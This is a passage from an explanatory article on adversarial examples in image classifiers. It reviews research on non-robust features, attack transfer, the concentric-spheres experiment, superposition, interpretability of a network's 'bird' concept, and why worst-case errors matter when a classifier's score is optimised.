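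Nakkiran's main contribution was to construct adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the one under attack, each from a new random start, and searched for a change that minimises

(the attacked network's loss for the wrong label) + (the ten other networks' average loss for the correct label).

The search therefore looks for changes that fool one network but that the others still classify correctly. He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with shifted labels and a straight-line distance limit of 2.5, five times the original.

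| | Ordinary attack | Attack that avoids transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the wrong label sought | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| A newly trained network gives the same wrong label | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After training on the images: clean photographs labelled correctly | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After training on the images: clean photographs given the shifted label | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The same network thus has adversarial examples of both kinds, and the search method determines which kind a tester finds. The new network doesn't always rely more on faint patterns than on visible content, either. When Nakkiran used an ordinary attack with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the new network gave clean photographs the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7% of the time.

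His result also helps address the worry that the second network in the relabelling experiment succeeded merely by copying the first, whose predictions were used as the training labels. The images in the right-hand column were also labelled with the attacked network's predictions, but the new network learned nothing from them about the correct labels, so copying alone can't explain the original result.

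Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a classifier that adds up the pixels would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its answer on almost every test image. Something similar could happen in real classifiers, since ImageNet's labels also contain many mistakes, although few of them confuse a bird with something else.

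Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), but argued that fixing the bugs wouldn't eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain.

### Patterns that only some training tasks pick up

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise the deeper objection that a truly useful pattern should help a network whatever task it trains on, as edges and colours do. A meaningless mark stamped on every training photograph of a bird would also predict the label, but we wouldn't call it part of what birds look like.

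They made two sets of training images, one containing the patterns that an ordinary network relies on and the other those of an adversarially trained network. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways. One used the labels. The other three trained without labels: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden parts, and removing noise. Finally, they added a simple classifier on top of each network and computed

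relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the extracted patterns ÷ accuracy after training on the original photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four results was 0.791 for the adversarially trained network's patterns and 0.307 for the ordinary network's. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

The low score doesn't show that the patterns are accidents. The search made each image carrying the ordinary network's patterns by changing a randomly chosen photograph until that network's internal activity matched its activity for a different photograph, which supplied the label. The visible content therefore had nothing to do with the label. Nothing in training without labels pushes a network to ignore the visible content in favour of a faint pattern, so we'd expect such a network to score badly even if the pattern does occur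 in photographs of birds. The experiment does give good evidence that networks learn such patterns mainly because the patterns help predict the labels.

Li and colleagues' second criticism is better supported. Ilyas and colleagues had also made a training set intended to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. If so, cleaning up the photographs could repair the classifier. But little of the robustness remained under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on such a set gave a robust accuracy of 2.0% for changes of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the cleaned images still contained non-robust features.

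The relabelling result is the part of the original claim that still holds, especially with shifted labels. Some attacks on ordinary classifiers work by adding patterns that help to predict the labels of real photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such patterns are also common in medical images, so they aren't limited to the standard collections. None of these experiments measures what share of a bird region the patterns account for.

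### When a second network makes the same mistake

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which may even give the same wrong label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats this as evidence against simple overfitting, since separate networks would be unlikely to overfit in the same way, just as two hastily written programs would be unlikely to contain the same bug. Ilyas and colleagues trained each of five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that then classified clean photographs most accurately were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's images fit the same trend, because they did not fool other networks and training on them did not help a network classify clean photographs.

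Shared mistakes could still come from something the networks have in common other than the birds, as Buckner warned with his comparison to lens flare. Li and colleagues found some support for this: adversarial examples transferred well between three different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained on different tasks. To check whether a false inclusion reflects more than how the networks were trained, a tester should include at least one network that learned without labels.

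Crawford and colleagues turned transfer into a score for individual images. They train four more networks of the same design from new random starts, average their answers, and compute

score = (difference between the average answers to the original and altered images) ÷ (typical difference between real photographs with those two labels).

A score near 1 means that, to the other networks, the altered truck is about as different from the original as a real bird is. A score near 0 means that the alteration makes no important difference to them, so the image exploits a bug in one network. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, many of the smallest successful changes exploited bugs, while most larger ones used predictive patterns. Adversarial training strongly protected networks against bugs. An attacker could still manipulate predictive patterns in these networks, but needed changes of about 32/255.

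They also found a check that doesn't require training more networks, for use on networks whose training included random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts. After similar changes to the altered images, 95.1% of those made by an ordinary attack kept the wrong label. Only 3.9% of those made by the method that avoids transfer kept it, and 85.7% went back to the original label. The result depends on how strong the random changes are.

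The score assumes that networks of the same design learn nearly the same boundaries from different random starts. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this for many designs, especially convolutional networks. Boundaries can be similar near ordinary photographs but differ on unusual images, such as the fooling images on which two AlexNets only partly agreed. This could explain the apparent conflict with the finding of D'Amour and colleagues, whose equally accurate networks diverged on stress tests.

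Fragile patterns may also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's validation set. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the adversarially trained one alone on 4.3%. When the finest detail was removed from the images in that 4.3%, the ordinary network labelled 31.8% of them correctly. But it had originally got all of them wrong, so any change could only raise its score. Two ordinary networks would also disagree on some photographs, so fragile patterns probably account for only part of the 4.3%.

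In a second, more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers moved the fine detail from a misleading image onto a photograph that both networks had labelled correctly. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The detail therefore misleads only when it lines up with the rest of its own picture, unlike a stamp that would get any photograph labelled "crane". Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but a similar number of others joined it. We would expect this if the boundary passes close to many photographs, so that a slight shift changes which of them fall on the wrong side.

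### A boundary that is wrong by accident

In the spheres experiment, nothing in the data favours one direction over another, so any lopsidedness in the boundary must come from the learning method or from chance in the sample. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, placed points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. One of their networks could learn only boundaries of the form

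α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² = 1,

where the x's are a point's coordinates along the boundary's own axes. The network labels a point "inner" if the sum is below 1 and "outer" if it is above. It is right about every possible point only if each α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.592, and 1.

Suppose the first 250 α's are 0.5 and the other 250 are 1.1, so all 500 are wrong. A point where the outer sphere meets one of the first 250 axes has a sum of 0.5 × 1.69 = 0.845, so the network labels it "inner". A point where the inner sphere meets one of the other 250 axes has a sum of 1.1, so the network labels it "outer".

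A random point lies along no single axis. Let s be the share of its squared length that falls on the first 250 axes. For a point on the inner sphere, the sum is

0.5 × s + 1.1 × (1 − s) = 1.1 − 0.6 × s.

Over random points, s averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.032. The sum therefore averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.019, so the boundary is about 10.6 standard deviations from the average. On the outer sphere every sum is 1.69 times as large, so the average is 1.352, the standard deviation is 0.032, and the boundary is about 11 standard deviations from the average.

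The values that are too low almost exactly cancel those that are too high. The network mislabels an inner point only if s falls below one sixth, which happens for fewer than one random point in 10^30, so testing random points would not reveal the fault. A gradient search would find it quickly by moving length from the first 250 axes to the others. From a typical inner point, the search has to move only 0.36 to reach a mislabelled point on the same sphere, while two random inner points are about 1.41 apart.

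The boundary the network learned from a million examples was nearly as bad. It got either 325 or 394 of the 500 α's wrong (the paper gives both figures). With an unlimited supply of new examples, the same network got all 500 right, so more data fixed the problem in this case. But when the researchers started from a perfect boundary, training lowered the average loss while making the worst errors worse, and after 1,000 steps a search could find mistakes again. A more typical network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points, but a search still found a mislabelled point at an average distance of 0.18 from a random inner point.

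*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the points almost perfectly from a modest sample, even under attack. It links any two points closer than a set distance. Points on the inner sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart and points on the outer sphere about 1.84 apart, so a limit just above 1.41 links the inner points into one tight group and leaves the outer points isolated. The sample therefore contained enough information to find the right boundary, but the networks' learning method failed to use it.

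Gilmer and colleagues also prove that on these spheres even a small error rate puts mistakes close to almost every point. Errors that cover a given share of the sphere are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. In many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap that covers just 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. With that error rate in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error would be at most about 0.1. The errors in the trained networks were about as far away as possible under the theorem.

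There may be more room for improvement with photographs. On MNIST digits, the researchers constructed a set that contained about 1% of the images, but the average distance from the images to the set was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The shape of the data therefore doesn't force a digit classifier's errors to be so close to the images, and adversarial training has moved them farther away without first lowering the ordinary error rate.

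### Simple functions and human concepts

Evidence suggests that training does not pick more or less at random among the huge number of functions that fit a set of photographs. This matters because very few of those functions match the human concept of a bird, so a random pick would almost certainly be a strange one. Networks with more weights than training examples do well on new photographs. In 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues showed that a continuous path along which the loss stays low can connect the weights from separate training runs. In 2022, Luca Moschella and colleagues found that networks trained on different data can develop internal descriptions so similar that one network can use another's without further training.

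A common explanation is that training favours simple functions. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. According to singular learning theory, the mathematical study of models with this redundancy, simpler functions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. The results on the black and white squares fit this explanation. After one pass through the data, the network had learned a simple boundary that resisted attack. It became fragile only as further training made it reproduce the wrong labels.

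A function that is simple for a network may not be the one people would choose. The network trained on stars and moons used position, which was easier for it to learn than shape. A texture may be simple for a convolutional network, while recognizing the outline of a heron requires it to relate distant parts of the picture. In the relabelling experiment, the new network could have learned that the images labelled "bird" showed cars, which is the first thing a person would notice, but it relied more on the faint patterns.

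The spheres add two more difficulties. People would describe the correct rule with a single number, the distance from the centre. The network could have learned that rule, but from a million examples it learned 500 unequal numbers instead. A rule can also be too simple and still pass every test. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that ignores 62% of a point's coordinates could misclassify only about one point in 10^14.

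A preference for simple functions is a reason to expect networks trained on the same photographs to have similar bird regions. But similar regions can still be wrong, because the networks may all have learned the same texture instead of the concept.

### How general is the weakness?

One explanation for why networks are so sensitive to small changes in their input is that they behave almost linearly over short distances. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another, that networks store more features than they have room to keep separate. Recent proofs about untrained networks suggest that the sensitivity is present before training.

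*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, for any fixed number of layers and any width. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, show how small the changes can be. For a network with a single output, whose sign decides between two labels, their argument runs as follows:

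1. With random weights, the output for a given image is probably not far from zero.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to the image is probably not small.
3. The gradient hardly changes over a short distance.
4. A short step along the gradient therefore moves the output past zero and flips the label.

The step needed is roughly the image's distance from the all-black image, divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. For a 224 × 224 image of medium brightness, that is about 0.5, multiplied by a constant that the proof doesn't specify. By comparison, changing every value by one brightness level moves an image by 1.5. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the standard one that turns negative numbers into zero, and it limits how much the layers' widths may vary.

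An untrained network has learned nothing from the photographs, so its sensitivity can't come from a pattern in them. Its labels are meaningless, so flipping one isn't a mistake in the usual sense. The theorem doesn't apply to trained networks, but it makes their sensitivity less surprising. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the photographs and does nothing directly to remove the initial sensitivity.

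Other theorems cover every possible classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a proof that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if the images of each class are spread widely enough through image space. It also cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of the space. Photographs are probably closer to the second case, since they make up a tiny part of image space. Researchers have also found no change of a few brightness levels that makes people mistake a clear photograph of a bird for something else, so adversarial examples that small don't seem to be inevitable.

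## Looking inside the network for a bird concept

A tester who has a network's weights can record the numbers the network computes between the pixels and the label. If some of those numbers go up for birds, and the label "bird" depends on them, the network may contain something like a concept of a bird. But most such tests use only photographs, and a network could pass all of them and still label an image of static "bird".

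### What would count as a bird feature

A network computes in layers, each made up of units that output one number each, often zero. A layer of 512 units turns an image into 512 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 512 axes. A bird feature could be a single unit, which is one of those axes. It could also be a direction at an angle to the axes, so that many units each carry a small part of it. The strength of such a feature for a given image is

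(output of unit 1 × component 1) + (output of unit 2 × component 2) + …,

where the components say how far the direction points along each axis.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must activate when the input shows an instance of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

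A unit's activity on birds is easy to misjudge, because a unit can be active on most bird photographs and still be active more often on other photographs. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 photographs through a network, 5,000 of them with birds, and one unit is active on 4,000 of the bird photographs and 9,500 of the others. The unit is active on 80% of the bird photographs and inactive on 90% of the rest, but only about 30% of the photographs that activate it (4,000 of 13,500) contain birds.

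Researchers often illustrate a feature with the few images that activate it most. The nine images that activate this unit most could easily all be birds, and anyone who saw only those would call it a bird unit. A tester should sort the images by activation strength, divide them into bands, and look at a random sample from each band. The weak activations matter because the next layer adds them to the strong ones.

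### Single units

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues systematically compared units with concepts. They used images in which people had marked where each concept appeared, and found where each unit was most active. They then divided the overlap between the marked and active areas by the total area the two covered together.

Freiesleben finds the results unimpressive. The best examples in the paper score at most 30%, and a unit needed only 4% to count as a detector. If the two areas are equally large, they share 46% of their area at a score of 30% and 8% at a score of 4%. In a ResNet, which had the best results, only a small fraction of the units scored above 4% for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Yet as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

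A unit can reliably tell birds from other things and still get a low score. One that responds only to beaks would score badly for "bird" even if it were active on every bird and nothing else, because a beak is a small part of a bird. The score measures where in the picture a unit responds, so a tester still has to count how often it responds to birds and to other things.

Bau's team later tested the effect of removing units. According to Freiesleben, this barely changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on particular classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, and that they therefore don't represent the concept. But if the units are redundant, removing one would change little even if removing all of them changed a great deal. A better test would remove all the candidate units together, check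 whether the network gets worse at birds in particular, and compare the result with removing the same number of random units.

Networks don't seem to need units dedicated to particular classes. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos discouraged such units during training and found that this could improve accuracy, while encouraging them reduced it. A tester who finds no bird unit therefore can't conclude that the network has no bird feature.

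### Directions learned from examples

Been Kim and colleagues proposed a way to find a feature that is spread over many units:

1. Collect some images that show the concept and some that don't, and record a layer's activity for each.
2. Fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept's direction.
3. Shift the activity for other images slightly along this direction, and check whether the network's predictions change.

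The last step tests whether the network uses the direction, which its activity alone can't show. But the direction may represent anything that separates the two groups of images. Freiesleben notes that if the basketballs in a collection are its only orange objects, the "basketball" direction may be a direction for orange. Likewise, if most of the tester's bird images show sky, the "bird" direction may partly represent sky. The method also needs examples of the concept, so it can't uncover a pattern that the network uses but nobody has thought of.

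### Preferred images

Researchers also start from noise and use the gradient to raise a unit's activity, much as in the search for fooling images. They call the result a feature visualisation and often treat it as a picture of what the unit detects. Freiesleben describes three such searches on the same unit with slightly different settings. In the resulting images, people may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

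In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes these images the same way as photographs. They made visualisations for the labels of Inception-V1, an ImageNet network. At each layer, they measured how similar the activity for a label's visualisation was to the activity for photographs with that label. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs with the same label and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the activity for a synthetic cat was about as similar to the activity for a photographed pizza as to that for a photographed cat. The scores were higher in the last third.

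The same researchers showed that someone with control of a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing how it labels photographs. They also proved that knowing which images make a unit most and least active isn't enough to predict its activity on other images. For any network, there could be another with the same two extremes that behaves so differently in between that no rule could reliably tell, from those extremes alone, whether a new image's activity is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst case, and visualisations of an ordinary trained network may still give useful hints. The researchers recommend using visualisations to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm those ideas.

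Their layer-by-layer comparison could also help explain a false inclusion. Suppose a network labels a patch of static "bird", but its internal activity is unlike its activity for photographs of real birds until the last few layers. The network then probably reaches the label by a different route, so improving the features that respond to photographed birds might not fix the mistake.

### A detector has its own boundary

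A bird feature assigns a number to every possible image, just as the classifier's "bird" score does. Any threshold on that number separates images that activate the feature from images that don't, and this boundary can be as odd as the classifier's own. Geirhos and colleagues note that visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any natural image. A bird feature may therefore respond most strongly to images that people wouldn't call birds.

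Finding a bird feature isn't enough, and the last layer is the clearest example. In a classifier with the labels "bird" and "truck", the difference between the two scores is a weighted sum of the last layer's activity, so it corresponds to a direction in that layer. This direction detects birds exactly as well as the classifier does, and removing it would leave the classifier unable to tell birds from trucks. It therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, but it has the same false inclusions as the classifier because they share a boundary.

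Testers therefore need to run the same searches on an internal feature as on the label. They can slightly alter a truck image to activate the feature, slightly alter a bird image to deactivate the feature, and look for static that activates it strongly.

### How features overlap

A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. ResNet-18 has to compute scores for ImageNet's 1,000 labels from a layer of this size, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because most features are inactive on any one photograph; a picture of a heron, for example, rarely also contains a fire engine.

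Suppose that every direction has length 1. We can measure the overlap between two directions by multiplying their components and adding up the results, which gives 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If a feature overlaps the bird direction by 0.1 and has a strength of 1, it adds 0.1 to the reading for "bird". The network can learn to ignore readings this small. But suppose that 80 features each overlap the bird direction by 0.1, and that someone alters a photograph of a truck so that each of them rises by 0.05:

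80 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.4.

If the network ignores readings below 0.3, the truck now registers as a bird, although none of the 80 features changed much or had anything to do with birds. The small changes add up because they all move the reading in the same direction, as in the simple sums that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

How much the attacker gains depends on how changes are limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, the bird feature can add only 0.05, while the other 80 together add eight times as much. But 80 changes of 0.05 amount to a straight-line distance of about 0.45, slightly more than raising the bird feature directly by 0.4. The advantage of changing the other 80 features is that the attacker doesn't have to add anything bird-like to the picture.

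### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested this explanation on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then restore them. They chose the features themselves, so they could measure the overlap directly. They could also control it by changing how often each feature was active, because a network packs in more features when each one is rarely active.

They trained 30 such networks, in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. They then altered the inputs by 10% of their average length, in the direction that most damaged the restored features. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

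Next they trained similar networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. So in toy models, superposition and robustness each affect the other. The amount of superposition doesn't fully explain these networks' robustness, because they were often more robust than it would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

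### Sparse autoencoders

In a real image classifier, nobody knows the full list of features, so researchers have to estimate it. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

activity ≈ z₁ × direction 1 + z₂ × direction 2 + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the strengths of the features. A common version of the training minimises

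(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the strengths).

The second term keeps most of the strengths at zero, and λ controls how strongly it does so. Ideally, each direction on the list will stand for one recognisable thing, such as a bird.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activity more accurately. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to separate. This evidence is weaker than the toy results because reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly. They also tested the link in only one direction, because they had no way to change the superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

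They also found that the average number of active autoencoder features in the network's last stage rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. We would expect the larger rise if the multi-step attack worked by raising many features slightly. It could also mean that the autoencoder describes unfamiliar activity badly and needs more features to do it. In either case, a feature that responds only to birds among ordinary photographs might also respond to an attacked image of a truck, so a tester should include altered images when checking it.

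In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) list other weaknesses of the tool. The features it finds can depend on λ, the length of the list and the random starting weights. Some features are artefacts that play no part in the network's computation. A broad feature may also split into narrower ones when the list is longer, so one autoencoder might have a single feature for birds while another has separate ones for herons and finches.

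This makes removal tests hard to interpret. If a tester removes the "bird" feature and the network still recognises birds, the information may remain in the features for particular species, or in the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. So a failed removal test doesn't show that the network lacks a bird feature. To find out how complete the list is, the tester could run the rest of the network on only the reconstructed activity and measure how many birds the network still recognises.

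### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the directions from which a network computes its label scores, which anyone can read from the last layer's weights. They began with an artificial task in which each input number counts as evidence for one label, and the right answer is the label with the most evidence. They forced the network to pass this evidence through fewer dimensions than there were labels. For a given straight-line distance, the most effective attack then follows a simple rule:

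change to each input ∝ overlap between that input's direction and (direction of the wrong label − direction of the right label).

An attack therefore changes inputs unrelated to either label if their directions overlap with this difference. When 30 labels shared 10 dimensions, the changes found by a gradient search had a similarity of 0.96 to the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When there were as many dimensions as labels, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

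They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the label scores. An attack that made one network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". To test whether the overlaps predicted such side effects, they compared the overlaps with the score changes for every label except the correct one and the one the attack produced. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten labels.

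| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works best for networks that few people would want to use. Part of the fall in the last column is also expected, because there is little pattern to predict when label directions hardly overlap. But the prediction can also work well without a narrow layer. In a network without one, stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the network actually used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

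Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are evidence that it isn't necessary, because they are easy to fool even though their last layer has far more dimensions than there are labels. Overlap between label directions therefore can't be the whole explanation. Features in earlier layers may overlap more, but these experiments mostly concern the last layer.

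Their results on transfer bear on whether a false inclusion reflects a pattern in the photographs. In the artificial task, only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the inputs were unrelated. When the inputs tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Two bird classifiers might therefore accept the same altered truck because both learned similar overlaps from the same photographs, even though the alteration contains nothing found in real birds and does not predict them. Retraining from a new random start would not remove such a mistake. This is a concrete example of the artefacts shared by many networks that worry Buckner.

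### Evidence against a simple link

If overlapping features cause vulnerability, we would expect adversarial training to reduce the overlap. Bereska and colleagues found that it often does the opposite. They use a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share p of the total activity, then calculate

effective number of features = exp(−sum of p × ln p).

Four features with equal shares of the activity give a result of 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the result is about 2.6. Dividing the result by the number of units gives their measure of superposition.

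In small networks that sorted digits or clothing into two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, the number often fell, by as much as 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deep layers rose as much as fourfold.

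Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping some if it doesn't. This is hard to reconcile with the ResNet18 result from Gorton and Lewis, although the two teams used different photographs and measures, and both measures depend on autoencoders. The arrangement of the features may matter more than their number. A network could store more features and still be harder to attack if the features that overlap "bird" were hard to activate with small pixel changes. Neither study measured this in a real classifier.

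### Convex regions

Some researchers look for a concept in the shape of a region of the network's internal activity. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts form convex regions in a mental space, so anything directly between two examples of a concept is also an example. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested networks for this property in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*.

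They measured convexity in two ways. First, they took the activity for two images that the network gave the same label, chose ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score is the share of points that still get that label. Second, they linked each image to the ten images with the most similar activity, found the shortest path through these links between two images with the same label, and counted how many images on the path had that label.

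Networks for images, sound, text and other data all scored well above the level expected with random labels for convexity, and further training on labelled examples generally raised the scores. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, thinks convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn" (Jensen, 2025, *Peeking inside AI brains*).

In the last layer, however, the straight-line score is always perfect. Suppose "bird" leads "truck" by 2 at one point and by 4 at another. The scores are weighted sums of the activity, so the lead changes at a constant rate along the line between the points and never falls below 2. The same is true of a classifier that labels static "bird", so convexity in this layer isn't evidence of a human concept. This guarantee also covers only single labels. Each of ImageNet's 59 bird labels has a convex region in the last layer, but the union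 of those regions need not be convex.

Convexity in earlier layers is more informative because nothing guarantees it there. The networks tended to recognise classes better after training on labels if those classes were more convex beforehand, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24 for the two measures. Convexity therefore accounted for about 5 or 6% of the differences in how well the networks recognised the classes. The tests start from real examples, so they can show whether a region has gaps between photographs of birds, but not how far it extends beyond them.

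Convex regions don't have to match human judgments either. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) compared convexity with how often six vision transformers agreed with people about the odd one out of three pictures. Training the networks to label ImageNet raised last-layer convexity for broad categories of objects by an average of 26.9 percentage points. Agreement with people rose by only about 0.6 points on average, and individual networks ranged from a loss of 7.4 to a gain of 10, so more convex regions don't reliably bring more human judgments. When Dorszewski and colleagues instead adjusted the networks' activity to match people's choices, agreement rose by 13.7 points and convexity by 3.1, which suggests that making a network's similarity judgments more human may make its regions slightly more convex.

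### Whether a network can be said to have the concept

Freiesleben accepts that networks predict well, but thinks they probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts, and finds little evidence that they store the human ones in individual units. The popular argument he examines is that people use concepts to recognise things and networks now recognise the same things, so networks must have learned the same concepts and stored them in individual units.

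His evidence that networks learn something general is that engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one set of images to a different task with few new examples. This wouldn't work if the network had learned only the peculiarities of its first dataset. Adversarial examples are his main evidence that networks also use patterns people don't. They also suggest that a network can have a suitable feature and give it too little weight. For example, some networks label a panda "gibbon" because of a patch of gibbon-like texture, even though its shape should identify it as a panda. Similarly, a network could have a good feature for the shape of a bird and still label a truck "bird" because other features outweighed it. A tester should therefore check both whether the feature exists and how much the label depends on it.

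Philosophers disagree about how to describe what a network has learned. Florian Boge argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which function like concepts in some settings but lack their meaning and their connections to other concepts. Freiesleben and colleagues have defended a more deflationary view, that a network represents only the probability of each label given the image. Even a perfect estimate of these probabilities would not determine the label for static, so on this view a network could fully meet its training objective and still have an alien set.

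Most of Freiesleben's criticism concerns single units, and he leaves open whether networks hold human concepts in a more distributed form. He says he would accept that a unit represents a concept if the unit became active with the concept and removing the unit destroyed the concept's role in the network's predictions. Testers could apply the same standard to a direction that stands for "bird", using altered trucks, drawings and static as well as photographs. A direction that passed on all of these would be much better evidence of a bird concept than one that passed only on photographs.

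## When a misplaced boundary matters

A classifier that labels altered trucks and static as birds may still be good enough for its job. How much these mistakes matter depends on where its images come from and whether a person or program is looking for such mistakes.

### Three uses of a classifier

A misplaced boundary matters least when a classifier labels ordinary photographs. Walkers who use a phone app to identify birds never photograph static, so the app works just as well for them even if it would label many images of static as birds. Its makers should worry about the error rate on the pictures walkers take, including rare kinds such as a swift seen from below.

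A website that uses the same classifier to admit only bird photographs has a harder problem, because someone who wants to post an advertisement can keep altering it until the classifier accepts it. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the site's safety. Safety depends more on whether the attacker can see the classifier's weights, how many attempts the site allows, and how much the picture can change and still work as an advertisement. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

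In the third use, a misplaced boundary matters even without an attacker. Suppose a program generates images and keeps whichever one the classifier scores highest for "bird". It will keep a false inclusion over a real bird whenever the false inclusion scores higher. Because the program optimises for the classifier's score, the classifier's worst errors matter more than its typical ones.

### The best of a hundred, and the best of everything

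Suppose a camera at a bird feeder has taken 100 photographs, and we want to print the best picture of a bird. A classifier with two labels, "bird" and "other", scores them all, and we print the winner. Assume that its error rate on photographs like these is at most 0.03%, the bound that a clean run on 10,000 photographs supports. The chance that the 100 photographs include even one false inclusion is then at most

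100 × 0.0003 = 3%.

If the classifier recognises at least one real bird among the candidates, the winner can be a non-bird only if the classifier has mistaken a non-bird for a bird. We will therefore print a bird at least 97% of the time.

With a million photographs, the same error rate allows 300 false inclusions. Whether one of them ranks first depends on how high they score. If 50,000 of the photographs show birds that the classifier recognises, and the mistakes tend to score about the same as the birds, the chance that a mistake ranks first is 300 ÷ 50,300, or about 0.6%. But if the mistakes come from a pattern that pushes the score unusually high, such as a feathery fabric, one of the 300 could outscore every bird. The error count is the same in both cases, so a tester should look at the highest-scoring images.

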